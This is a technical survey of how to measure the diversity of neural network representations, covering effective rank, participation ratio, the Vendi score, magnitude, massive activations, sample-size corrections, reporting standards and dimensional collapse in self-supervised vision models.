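Schulte and Rügamer's more basic objection is that the estimates don't track true intrinsic dimension, even in a relative sense. Almost every layer of a neural network is a Lipschitz map, meaning it can stretch the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor. They prove that such a map cannot increase the intrinsic dimension, yet published estimates usually rise in the early layers. They found the same rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia text. In language models the true dimension is strictly zero at every layer, because there are only countably many finite sequences of tokens.

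This is a convincing reason not to take the estimates literally. But the theorem is about the limit where distances shrink to zero, and a finite sample only gives the dimension at some larger scale. If a layer amplified the noise around Facco and colleagues' plane, the estimate would rise above 2 while the true dimension stayed the same, but the rise would still reflect a real change in the point cloud.

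In practice, TwoNN may add little to the spectral measures. Schulte and Rügamer found that estimated dimension and the entropy of the eigenvalues rise and fall across layers in a very similar pattern. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, gives a reason to expect this, deriving that TwoNN approximates a participation ratio computed from singular values instead of eigenvalues when the cloud is Gaussian. In a Gaussian cloud, the variance of the squared distance between two random points, divided by the square of its mean, is 2 divided by the ordinary participation ratio. A higher participation ratio therefore makes distances more alike, which pushes r₂ / r₁ toward 1 and raises the TwoNN estimate.

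The participation ratio and TwoNN give different results when the points are dense enough for local shape to matter. For 1,000 points in a plane, Hadfield's participation ratio was 1.51, while TwoNN gave 1.94, close to the true value of 2. Ten thousand prompts in a space of 4,096 dimensions are probably far less dense. TwoNN can still be useful there, for example to predict accuracy, but calling its output "the intrinsic dimension" is an overstatement.

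### The Vendi score

Another group of measures starts from the similarity of every pair of items in a sample. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, have the researcher choose a similarity function that equals 1 for identical items, then fill an n × n matrix K with the similarities of all pairs. The eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n add up to 1, so they can serve as shares:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

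The score is 1 if all the items are identical and n if no two have anything in common. Four items that form two pairs of duplicates score 2 if the pairs have nothing in common. The score measures output variety when the items are texts or images, but the items can also be a model's internal representations.

The Vendi score reflects the number of different kinds of item in a sample better than the average dissimilarity between items, a common alternative. If a sample contains m equally common and completely different kinds of item, the average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/m. Going from 50 kinds to 100 raises the average dissimilarity only from 0.98 to 0.99 but doubles the Vendi score.

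The Vendi score has the same formula as effective rank, and with a linear kernel the two measures almost coincide. A linear kernel defines similarity as the dot product of two vectors. If n representations are scaled to length 1 and stacked as the rows of a matrix X, the kernel matrix is K = XXᵀ. The matrices XXᵀ/n and XᵀX/n have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and XᵀX/n is the covariance matrix without the mean subtracted. The Vendi score is therefore the effective rank of the uncentred unit-length vectors. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders of entropy. With the same kernel, order 2 gives the participation ratio of these uncentred vectors, and order infinity gives their stable rank.

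Subtracting the mean from the representations can change a diversity score greatly. Schulte and Rügamer report that Pythia's representations of different prompts have an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. One direction must then account for at least 80% of the eigenvalue total, which limits the Vendi score to about 9 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. After centring, the same representations could have an effective rank in the thousands. For Llama and Mistral, with an average similarity of about 0.2, the limit on the uncentred Vendi score is about 1,280. Differences in uncentred scores between these models could therefore mostly reflect the position of each model's mean representation.

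A Gaussian kernel, under which similarity falls off with distance, makes the score respond to curved shapes. But the score then counts distinguishable points rather than dimensions. For points on a circle, narrowing the kernel raises the score up to n, the number of inputs, although the circle's dimension is still 1. A general kernel also makes the computation much slower, with a running time that grows with the cube of n, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026).

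### Diffusion spectral entropy and magnitude

Diffusion spectral entropy, which Liao and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses a Gaussian kernel to compute the similarity of every pair of representations. It then rescales the similarity matrix to reduce the influence of sampling density. The rescaled matrix describes a random walk that tends to step between similar points. The measure is the entropy of each eigenvalue's share of the total. Researchers can raise the eigenvalues to a power t, the number of steps in the walk, before computing these shares.

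Diffusion spectral entropy depends on the width of its kernel. If the kernel is very narrow, each point resembles only itself, and if it is very wide, all points look alike. Arputharaj and colleagues find the measure uninformative in both cases. They also compared it with Self-Cluster, a simpler measure of how far unit-length representations are from an even spread over a sphere. Across 260 vision models, the rank correlation between the two was between −0.998 and −0.999 on each of six datasets. For a given width and number of inputs, Self-Cluster depends only on the participation ratio of the uncentred, unit-length vectors. At the settings Arputharaj and colleagues used, diffusion spectral entropy was therefore very close to a spectral measure but took more computation.

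Magnitude is more distinctive. Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues (2024), in *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, convert each distance into a similarity, exp(−distance), invert the matrix of similarities, and add up all the entries of the inverse. The sum is an effective number of points. For two points at distance r, it works out as

magnitude = 2 / (1 + e^(−r)),

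which is 1 when the points coincide, 1.46 at a distance of 1 and 1.99 at a distance of 5. Multiplying all distances by a factor t and letting t grow gives a curve that starts at 1, where the whole cloud looks like one point, and climbs to n. Limbeck and colleagues use the area under this curve as their measure of diversity. It combines coarse and fine structure, and it responds to curvature. When they used the area to predict the curvature of a set of disks, the mean squared error was 0.05, against 0.16 for the best alternative they tested.

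Limbeck and colleagues criticise the Vendi score because adding a duplicate can change it. This is partly a disagreement about what diversity is. A sample with 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares has a Vendi score of 1.38 if the two kinds have zero similarity, because the score depends on the proportion of each kind. Duplicates don't affect magnitude, so it would approach 2 at large scales. The difference matters little when every checkpoint of a model processes the same probe corpus.

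A bigger drawback for tracking training is that magnitude depends on the scale of the cloud. If all representations doubled in length, the area over a fixed range of t would rise even though the shape had not changed. Effective rank and participation ratio would stay the same. A researcher could correct for scale by first dividing all distances by their median, but would have to report this step.

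### Superposition and feature counts

A spectral measure cannot exceed the number of dimensions in a layer, but a model may store more features than that by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French".

Five features can share a plane, for example, if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When one feature is active, a readout along its own direction gives 1, and readouts along the other four give at most 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies the active feature. The scheme fails when two non-adjacent features are active together, because the sum of their directions points at the corner between them. The model would then detect a feature that is absent and miss the two that are present. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely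 occur together.

If the five features are equally common and occur one at a time, the cloud has two equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 2. Three features at the corners of a triangle, or fifty around a circle, would also give 2. So a researcher could not tell from the spectrum that a model had lost most of its features.

A researcher could try to count features directly with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary often has many times more entries than the layer has dimensions. The simplest measure would be the number of entries that are ever active when the model runs on the probe corpus. A better one would be the exponential of the entropy of their activation frequencies, which gives an effective number of features.

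Counting the features an autoencoder learns is in principle closer to what people mean by diversity than any count of directions. But the result depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty on active entries, and a larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones. Representations that lie on a circle have no natural number of entries, since the autoencoder can cover the circle with ten arcs or a hundred. The autoencoder also reconstructs representations imperfectly, and the count leaves out features in the part it misses.

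An autoencoder trained on an early checkpoint of a model may also fit a later one badly, so the feature count could fall even if the model has lost no features. Training a new autoencoder for each checkpoint avoids this but makes the dictionaries hard to compare. A feature count is probably most useful as a check on other measures, with the same autoencoder settings used throughout and the reconstruction error reported beside it.

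### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Even a perfect feature count would not show how a network organises its features. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training toward a fixed objective tends to produce "fractured entangled representations", even when the outputs are excellent. In a fractured representation, one concept is split into disconnected copies. In an entangled one, mechanisms that should be independent affect each other.

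Each of their picture-drawing networks takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so any neuron's activity over all inputs can be viewed as a picture. The well-organised networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked from sets of 15 and bred new ones from them. Kumar and colleagues converted the network for a skull into a standard layered form without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent.

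Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the Picbreeder network, but only at the output of the trained network. The Picbreeder network's neurons show only 24 distinct patterns. Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the Picbreeder network opens the mouth or closes an eye, while changing any weight in the trained network only distorts the picture. Networks for a butterfly and an apple gave similar results, and changing one weight in the Picbreeder apple network swings the stem from side to side.

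They found that networks with only the standard ReLU activation function were disorganised too, so the disorganisation doesn't depend on the unusual mixture of activation functions in the original networks. They also tested whether the trained network might be well organised along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Re-expressing each layer in its principal components made the trained skull network look only slightly more orderly, and changing its weights in random directions still distorted the skull.

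The cause is less clear. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm was given the finished images as fixed targets and produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than gradient descent. Comparing the trained network with the Picbreeder network is also somewhat unfair, because the trained network was optimized to match one picture and not rewarded for being able to vary it. Training on many skulls might produce a network that represents symmetry once, but Kumar and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

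The evidence from large models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model can learn to give correct answers everywhere and still be fractured inside, as the skull network is. That is fair, but then failures support the hypothesis while successes don't count against it, so testing it requires looking inside the models. They also suggest that superposition is likely a consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry. It need not be, since five features can share two dimensions in an orderly way, as in the pentagon.

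Kumar and colleagues don't report a dimension count for their networks, but at the output layer every measure of diversity must give practically the same value for both skull networks, because they produce practically the same colour for every pixel. In the hidden layers, redundant copies of a concept raise the dimension count only if they differ. Two neurons carrying identical signals are perfectly correlated and count as one dimension, while two copies that respond to different inputs, such as the two sides of the skull, count as two.

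A dimension count also describes only the activations that a set of inputs produces, whereas fracture concerns how the network responds to being changed. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes this point in causal terms, noting that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still disagree under intervention. Detecting fracture therefore requires changing weights or activations and checking whether related behaviours change together. For the skull, this produces a row of pictures that anyone can inspect for symmetry. A language model is much harder to check this way because nobody can run it on every possible input.

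## Taking the measurement on a real model

Besides the set of inputs, a measurement of diversity depends on choices that papers don't always state. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the effective rank of one middle layer is 1.06 or 309, depending on whether the researcher first scales every token's vector to the same length. Both figures come from *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026), which documents its procedure in enough detail to serve as a running example.

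### Fix the probe corpus

The probe corpus should contain texts the model has not trained on, and every checkpoint should process exactly the same tokens. Wang set aside 256 examples from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and responses, tokenized them once, cut each at 256 tokens, and reused the stored tokens for every measurement. The formatting must also be identical. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a different prompt template can change how often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers.

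The corpus limits what the measurement can detect. If it contains no harmful requests, the representations cannot vary along an axis that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so the researcher could not tell if the model had lost that axis.

Mixed corpora pose a different problem because the differences between groups of texts also take up directions. The averages of nine languages can span up to eight directions, and if the averages are far apart, those directions may hold most of the variance. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues measured nine languages separately and averaged the results.

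### Choose layers and token positions

The best layer to measure depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) found that simple classifiers trained on a model's representations did best with layers 25% to 75% of the way through the model, while next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer. A middle layer is therefore more relevant to a classifier that detects harmful requests, while the last layer is more relevant to text generation. Measuring an early, a middle and the last layer is safer than picking one, since a change in one layer may not appear in the others.

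Researchers usually take vectors from the last token of each text, from every token, or from the average over each text's tokens. The last token gives one vector per text, so 256 texts can span at most 255 directions after centring, even in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Wang used every token except padding (the filler that makes texts equally long), which gave about 31,000 vectors in 1,024 dimensions. But tokens from the same text are not independent, and much of their variance reflects differences between words rather than between texts. Averaging over each text removes most of the variation between words.

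The choice of token position can reverse the apparent pattern across layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues analysed all the tokens of a text together in six models and found that diversity drops sharply in the middle layers. Chun and colleagues analysed only the last token of each sentence in a Llama 3 model and found that dimensionality rises toward the middle layers and then falls. The two studies also used different texts and measures, but whether the first token of each text is included is probably enough to explain the conflict.

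Letting the measurement position vary can mislead, as work in a related field shows. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) examines comparisons between sparse autoencoders in which each autoencoder's own activations determine the token where researchers measure its effect. When the position was the same for both autoencoders, the share of variance attributed to the autoencoders for identical features fell from 7.6% to 0.0% in one case and from 11.9% to 2.4% in another.

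### Check for massive activations and outlier dimensions

The first token matters because transformers often give it a few massive activations. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a common definition, in which an activation is massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), these activations appear at the start of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They occur in a few fixed coordinates, persist from the shallow to the middle layers, and fade toward the final layers. Because full stops can have massive activations, a researcher who uses last tokens should check whether all the texts end in one.

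An outlier dimension is a coordinate with large values across many tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) identifies 10 of them in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which are coordinates where massive activations occur. Leaving out the first token may therefore remove most of the massive activations without affecting the outlier dimensions.

A single token can dominate the spectrum because variance depends on squared lengths. If the first of 256 tokens has a vector 1,000 times as long as each of the others, it accounts for 99.97% of the total squared length. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version. For the matrix of one text's token vectors, the largest singular value σ₁ satisfies

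σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where M is the squared length of the first token's vector, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. If M is much larger than R, one direction dominates however varied the other tokens are.

They also tested this by removing what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, which kept that token's vector within about twice the length of the others. The entropy of the spectrum then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 in the middle layers instead of falling to 0.02, so most of the apparent compression came from one token.

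Centring doesn't solve this problem when the researcher pools all positions. Ordinary tokens far outnumber first tokens, so the average vector is close to the ordinary tokens' vectors and the first tokens' vectors remain extremely far from it. If the researcher takes only first tokens, centring removes nearly everything, because their vectors become almost identical across inputs, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes.

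Massive activations can also distort a curve of diversity over training. In two Pythia models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw them emerge around step 1,000 of pretraining. An uncorrected measurement of the middle layers would show a sharp drop in diversity at that point, even if the representations of tokens without massive activations were as varied as before.

The size of the problem differs between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B and an OLMo model. In models with large activations in the middle layers, one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance there, while the other models needed hundreds of components. The low figure for Llama 3 8B seems to conflict with the long first-token vectors that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in the same model. Measuring at different token positions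 might explain the conflict. Either way, a researcher should check each model directly.

Changing the architecture may not help either. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes two small models with a separate, protected channel for the information they decode into an answer. Training still produced the same kind of outlier inside that channel.

A simple example shows how a dominant direction affects the measures. Suppose one direction holds 90% of the variance and 999 others share the rest equally. The model then loses 499 of the small directions, and the remaining 500 take over their variance.

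| Cloud | Participation ratio | Effective rank | 95% count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant direction and 999 others | 1.2 | 2.8 | 501 |
| Dominant direction and 500 others | 1.2 | 2.6 | 251 |
| 999 others alone | 999 | 999 | 950 |
| 500 others alone | 500 | 500 | 475 |

With the dominant direction included, the participation ratio does not reveal the loss of half the directions, and effective rank barely changes. The 95% count does reveal it, as does RankMe, which uses singular values and is 737 for the cloud in the first row. Wang's middle layer was even more extreme, with 99.5% of its variance along one direction. Its effective rank was 1.06 and could barely fall further, while its RankMe was 120.

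A report should therefore give the largest direction's share of the variance, then both measures with and without the outlier. It should handle outliers the same way at every checkpoint, for example by leaving out the first token. Removing the largest direction at each checkpoint is less reliable, because it may remove something different each time.

Reporting only the cleaned figure would be a mistake, because massive activations appear to have a function. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues link them to attention sinks, where attention heads focus on the first token and so add almost nothing to the others. A change in the outlier may be a real change in how the model works, even though it is weak evidence about the diversity of the other tokens.

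### Decide on centring and scaling

Without centring (subtracting the average vector), the average can dominate these measures, as it can the Vendi score. In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied small world models, which learn to predict how a scene changes when an agent acts. In the untrained models, differences between inputs made up only about 0.01% of the vectors' total squared length. The effective rank would have been almost exactly 1 without centring, but with centring it was 33 for one of the models.

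Diversity concerns differences between inputs, so the centred version is the better default. Centring can change whether the score rises or falls. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B with a learning rate 15 times too high, using three random seeds (which set the chance elements of a training run). Uncentred RankMe fell in all three runs, by 4.7 to 16.4. Centred RankMe rose in two runs, by 14.4 and 10.5, and fell by 1.5 in the third.

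One can also centre the matrix the other way, by subtracting each input's average over the neurons. Chun and colleagues point out that this generally gives a different dimensionality, which describes patterns among neurons rather than how the model distinguishes inputs.

Scaling divides each token's vector by its root-mean-square value, so that all vectors have the same length. In Wang's measurements, this raised the effective rank of the middle layer from 1.06 to 309. The last layer's effective rank hardly changed, from 192.9 to 192.2, probably because Wang measured that layer after the model's own final normalisation. The middle layer therefore looks almost completely collapsed before scaling and more diverse than the last layer after it.

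Scaling vectors to the same length discards any information in their lengths. This is reasonable for most current language models, which apply a similar normalisation before each layer processes the vector. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is harder to justify because it removes differences in variance that the measures should capture.

Centring can hide collapse. When Sun and colleagues trained a world model without any protection against collapse, it mapped all inputs to practically the same vector. Yet its effective rank was 69.4, higher than the 53 or so in their healthy runs. The differences between inputs made up less than a millionth of the total squared length, so the effective rank reflected rounding error. Effective rank doesn't depend on how large these differences are, so a report should also state what share of the squared length is left after centring.

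### Collect the activations

The researcher then runs the stored tokens through each checkpoint with dropout (the random silencing of neurons during training) switched off, and leaves out padding. A running mean and a running sum of products are enough for computing the covariance matrix, which takes about 134 megabytes for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Keeping the vectors as well lets the researcher estimate uncertainty later. In Wang's case they would take only about 63 megabytes per layer.

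Numerical precision matters for the small eigenvalues. Language models often run in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Wang collected activations in that format but added them up in 64-bit precision, which keeps further rounding errors from building up in the small eigenvalues.

### Compute two measures and correct for the number of inputs

Effective rank and the participation ratio both come from the same covariance matrix, and both tend to be too low when the corpus is small. Chun and colleagues worked out the approximate error for the participation ratio. If γ is its true value, P the number of inputs and Q the number of neurons that the researcher observes, then on average

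1 / estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ.

The 1/Q term is important in neuroscience, where electrodes record a small sample of the brain's neurons. In an AI model, the researcher can observe every neuron in a layer, treat them as the whole population and drop this term. The researcher would then measure a true participation ratio of 500 as 143 with 200 inputs, 333 with 1,000 and 476 with 10,000.

The 1/P term arises because the usual calculation also compares each input with itself. If all vectors have length 1 and their average is zero, the inverse of the participation ratio is the average squared similarity between two independently chosen inputs. If the true participation ratio is 500, this average is 0.002. The usual estimate averages over all pairs in the sample, including each input paired with itself, which has a similarity of 1. With 200 inputs, one pair in 200 is an input paired with itself,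 so these pairs add 0.005 to the average, more than twice the true value.

The correction leaves these pairs out. Centring makes the full formula longer by adding products of three or four inputs, all of which must be different. The corrected estimate is still slightly biased, because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is itself biased, but this bias is usually far smaller than that of the uncorrected estimate. Chun and colleagues provide a version that corrects only for the sampling of inputs, which is the right one for AI models.

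The simple formula assumes that the input vectors have similar lengths, the neurons have similar overall activity, the data are centred, and P, Q and γ are all large. When lengths vary, the effective number of inputs is smaller. If a tenth of the inputs account for nearly all the squared length, 1,000 inputs count as only about 100, and a true value of 500 is measured as 83 instead of 333. The correction allows for unequal lengths but assumes that the inputs are independent. For pooled tokens, a natural extension would be to leave out every pair of tokens from the same text.

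Chun and colleagues tested the correction on their Llama 3 model with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using subsamples of different sizes. Correcting only for the sampling of inputs worked as well as correcting for both inputs and neurons, while correcting only for neurons did no better than the plain estimate. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the plain estimate was far too low at every layer. It still had roughly the right shape across layers, but finer changes were visible only in the corrected estimate.

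Using the same corpus for every checkpoint doesn't cancel the error. Suppose the true participation ratio falls by half, from 500 to 250. With 200 inputs, the estimate falls from 143 to 111, a drop of only 22%. With 10,000 inputs, it falls from 476 to 244, a drop of 49%.

The formula does not apply to effective rank, which has a different sampling error. For a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in 500 directions, both measures should be 500, but 1,000 inputs give an effective rank of about 389 and a participation ratio of about 333. A gap between the two measures may therefore come from a small sample rather than the shape of the spectrum. Recomputing effective rank on half and a quarter of the texts can check for this. If it is still rising with the number of texts, the corpus is too small.

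*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) divides both measures by the number of inputs or the layer's width, whichever is smaller. This doesn't remove the error and can make it worse. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a true participation ratio of 500 would give a normalized value of 0.71 with 200 inputs and 0.12 with 10,000. Chakraborty and colleagues found that their model rankings were broadly stable across sample sizes, but the absolute values are hard to compare between studies.

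Differences in model width can distort the measurement in a similar way. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) corrects an earlier version, which reported that variation within categories shrank 145-fold from the smallest to the largest Pythia model. The formula depended on the scale of the vectors, and the ratio of the models' widths accounted for a factor of 64. With a formula that did not depend on scale, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

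### Estimate the uncertainty

A measurement is uncertain because another set of texts would have given a different result. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the existing texts, with replacement, and repeating the calculation on each sample. The researcher should draw whole texts rather than single tokens, because treating 31,000 related tokens as independent would make the confidence interval much too narrow. If the texts fall into groups, the researcher should resample the groups as well. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) uses this approach for African languages, drawing languages first and then examples within each.

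Bootstrap samples underestimate the number of dimensions because drawing with replacement produces duplicates, which look like a loss of diversity. The duplicates roughly double the 1/P term. With 200 inputs and a true participation ratio of 500, the plain estimate is 143 but the bootstrap samples average about 83, so the whole bootstrap interval could lie below the plain estimate. One solution is to apply the correction and also leave out pairs of duplicates. Another is to compare two checkpoints on the same resampled texts, since the error then affects both in the same direction.

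Resampling texts doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the developers trained the model again. Measuring that requires several training runs with different seeds. Wang treats each run as a single observation because successive checkpoints from one run are strongly correlated. Across three healthy runs, effective rank averaged 174.8 with a standard deviation of 1.6. With the excessive learning rate, it averaged 183.2 with a standard deviation of 4.2, and Wang does not count this difference as real.

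### Compare with a baseline and define a loss

A healthy run at the same training step is a better baseline than the starting checkpoint, because diversity also changes in healthy training. In Wang's experiment, effective rank fell from about 192 in the pretrained model to 175 after 1,000 steps of healthy fine-tuning. A threshold set at a 5% fall from the starting value would have raised a false alarm.

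Sun and colleagues turn this comparison into a definite criterion. They wanted to know whether a faster implementation of attention made their world models more likely to collapse. For each of ten seeds, they trained one model with the standard implementation, as a reference, and others with the faster one. They computed the effective rank of two successive representations in each model, divided each by its maximum possible value, and kept the smaller result, r. They then compared models with the same seed after the same amount of training, using

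log ratio = ln(r of the candidate / r of the reference).

A log ratio of zero means no difference, and halving and doubling are equally far from zero. Sun and colleagues resampled the recorded episodes in their probe set 10,000 times to get a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the log ratio, and recorded a drop only if the interval's upper bound was below zero. For example, if r is 0.15 for the candidate and 0.20 for the reference, the log ratio is −0.29. This would count as a drop if the upper bound were −0.05, but not if it were +0.03.

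Using the same seed gives both models the same initial weights and order of training data, but it doesn't remove all chance. The two implementations of attention perform the same calculation with slightly different rounding, and switching the encoder's implementation made training runs diverge at the first step. One pair of runs is therefore weak evidence, which is a good reason to use ten.

The criterion also sets no minimum size for a drop, so with a large enough probe corpus, a fall of 1% could count. A researcher who cares only about larger losses could require the upper bound to be below ln 0.9 (about −0.11), which corresponds to a fall of at least 10%. The researcher should set this threshold before anyone looks at the results.

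A model's effective rank can drop without the model getting worse at its task. With the faster implementation and a standard safeguard against collapse, rank dropped in five of the ten models after one epoch (one pass through the training data). The ten models succeeded in 31.9% of control episodes on average, compared with 32.0% for the reference group. Effective rank counts directions whether or not the task uses them, so a drop can reflect the loss of directions that don't affect performance.

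A less reassuring explanation, however, is that the models with a drop may have had little performance to lose. The reference models also performed poorly, given that untrained models already succeeded in 21.5% of episodes and models with Sun and colleagues' own remedy reached 65%. The harm may have come later, since after a second epoch the group with the faster implementation succeeded in 40.0% of episodes and the reference group in 48.9%. These group averages don't show whether the models with a drop were the ones that fell behind.

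Individual runs also vary widely. In one run of a second type of world model, differences between inputs made up only 5.3% of the squared length of the representations, yet the model succeeded in 92.3% of episodes. In another run, the share was 0.2% and the model succeeded in 27% of episodes. Severe collapse probably ruins performance, but a researcher has to measure task success separately to know whether a given drop in diversity matters.

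### What a report should state

The table lists what another researcher would need to reproduce the number, with values from Wang's healthy fine-tuning runs. The stored tokens, eigenvalues and code should accompany it.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | Qwen3-0.6B after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Dolly |
| Probe corpus and formatting | 256 unseen Dolly examples, cut at 256 tokens and tokenised once |
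| Token positions and number of vectors | Every token except padding, about 31,000 |
| Layer and width | Last layer, after the final normalisation, 1,024 dimensions |
| Scaling and centring | Every token scaled to the same length, then centred |
| Largest direction's share of the variance | 13.1% in the pretrained model |
| Share of squared length left after centring | About 61% |
| Numerical precision | Activations in bfloat16, covariance in 64-bit |
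| First measure, with its formula | Effective rank from eigenvalue shares, 174.8 |
| Second measure, with its formula | 95% count, 689.7 on average |
| Correction for the number of inputs | None |
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation across three seeds: 1.6 for effective rank, 0.6 for the 95% count |
| Baseline and criterion for a loss | These runs are the baseline for the damaged ones, with differences in pooled standard deviations |

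## Whether a higher number means a better representation

Researchers first put these measures to practical use in computer vision. Self-supervised vision models learn from images without labels, and their training loss is often a poor guide to how useful their representations are. If the number of directions in use predicted usefulness, developers could compare models without labelled data. Counting directions works fairly well for detecting one failure, dimensional collapse, but the evidence conflicts on whether it predicts usefulness more generally.

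### Dimensional collapse

Many self-supervised models learn by comparing altered copies of the same image, such as two crops with different colours. Training pulls the copies' vectors together so that the alterations have little effect on them. A model could match the copies' vectors perfectly by giving every image the same vector, which researchers call complete collapse. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR prevent this by also pushing the vectors of different images apart.

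In dimensional collapse, the vectors still differ, but only along some of the available directions. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and computed the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional output. Some had dropped to nearly zero, even though the loss pushes the vectors for different images apart.

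They found two causes by analysing simplified linear networks. In a network with one weight matrix W, training changes the weights according to

dW/dt = WX, where X = Σ_images − Σ_alterations.

Σ_images is a weighted covariance of the differences between images, and Σ_alterations is the corresponding covariance for the differences between altered copies of one image. If the alterations change colour more than colour varies between images, X is negative along the colour direction. The weights along that direction shrink exponentially until the network stops representing colour. The other cause appears in networks with two or more layers, even when the alterations are mild. Each singular value of the weights grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so those that start small fall further behind the larger ones.

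SimCLR protects its representations from collapse with a projector, a small network added on top of the main network (the encoder) during training. The loss is applied to the projector's output, but developers then discard the projector and use the encoder's output as the representation. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a projector, the representation collapsed. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on top of the frozen model, reached 51.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 66.5% when the model was trained with a projector. Collapse may not explain the whole drop, since removing the projector also changes how the loss trains the encoder. However, *Exploring the Gap Between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning* (He and Ozay, 2022) also found that how evenly a model spreads its variance affects generalisation, particularly when labels are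 scarce.

### α-ReQ, RankMe and LiDAR

Agrawal and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the best representations have a spectral exponent α close to 1, as recordings from the visual cortex of mice and macaques do. A perfectly even spectrum has an exponent of 0, so under this proposal the most diverse representation is not the best one. They argue that both extremes are harmful when a linear readout is trained by gradient descent. A large α makes the readout learn very slowly along the low-variance directions, while a small α worsens their upper bound on its error on new data.

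In tests on layers of three families of vision models, linear probes did best where α was near 1. However, the deepest layers had both the α values closest to 1 and the best accuracy, so depth could explain much of this correlation. A more convincing test varied the training settings of one self-supervised method, Barlow Twins, and found that α distinguished good models from bad ones when the training loss no longer could. Computing α on ImageNet took about 4 minutes, compared with 58 for a linear probe.

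Agrawal and colleagues also explain why a good α can't guarantee a good representation. Shuffling the vectors so that each image received another image's vector would leave the cloud of points and α unchanged, but a linear probe would have almost nothing to learn. The same applies to effective rank, the participation ratio and TwoNN, which also depend only on the cloud.

Garrido and colleagues claimed more directly that higher RankMe means higher accuracy. They reasoned that a linear readout cannot create new independent directions, so a low-rank input limits how well the readout can fit the labels. They trained 110 models with five self-supervised methods and tested them on 11 datasets. Within each method, models with higher RankMe generally had higher accuracy. Choosing training settings by RankMe gave accuracy less than half a percentage point lower, on average, than choosing them by labelled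 ImageNet accuracy. α-ReQ was less dependable. In one comparison of learning rates, embeddings from the model chosen using α-ReQ gave 36.2% accuracy, compared with 59.7% for the model chosen using RankMe.

These results are impressive but limited in scope. Garrido and colleagues deliberately varied settings that directly influence the rank, so the models differed greatly in how far they had collapsed. They call high rank necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and some of their full-rank models did badly. They also advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method. Their argument implies that in classification, a higher rank stops helping once it exceeds the number of classes.

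Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, objected that a spectrum is too easy to manipulate. A single linear layer can stretch the short axes of a cloud until it is round, which raises the effective rank without adding any information. Their measure therefore discounts variation that doesn't help to tell images apart. For each of many images, a researcher makes several altered copies and computes

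Σ_LiDAR = Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2),

where Σ_b is the covariance of the images' average vectors and Σ_w is the covariance of the copies around those averages, plus a small constant. LiDAR is the effective rank of this matrix. Suppose two directions each have a total variance of 1, but differences between images account for 0.9 of it in one direction and 0.1 in the other. The ordinary effective rank is 2. The LiDAR eigenvalues are about 9 and 0.11, which gives a LiDAR score of 1.07.

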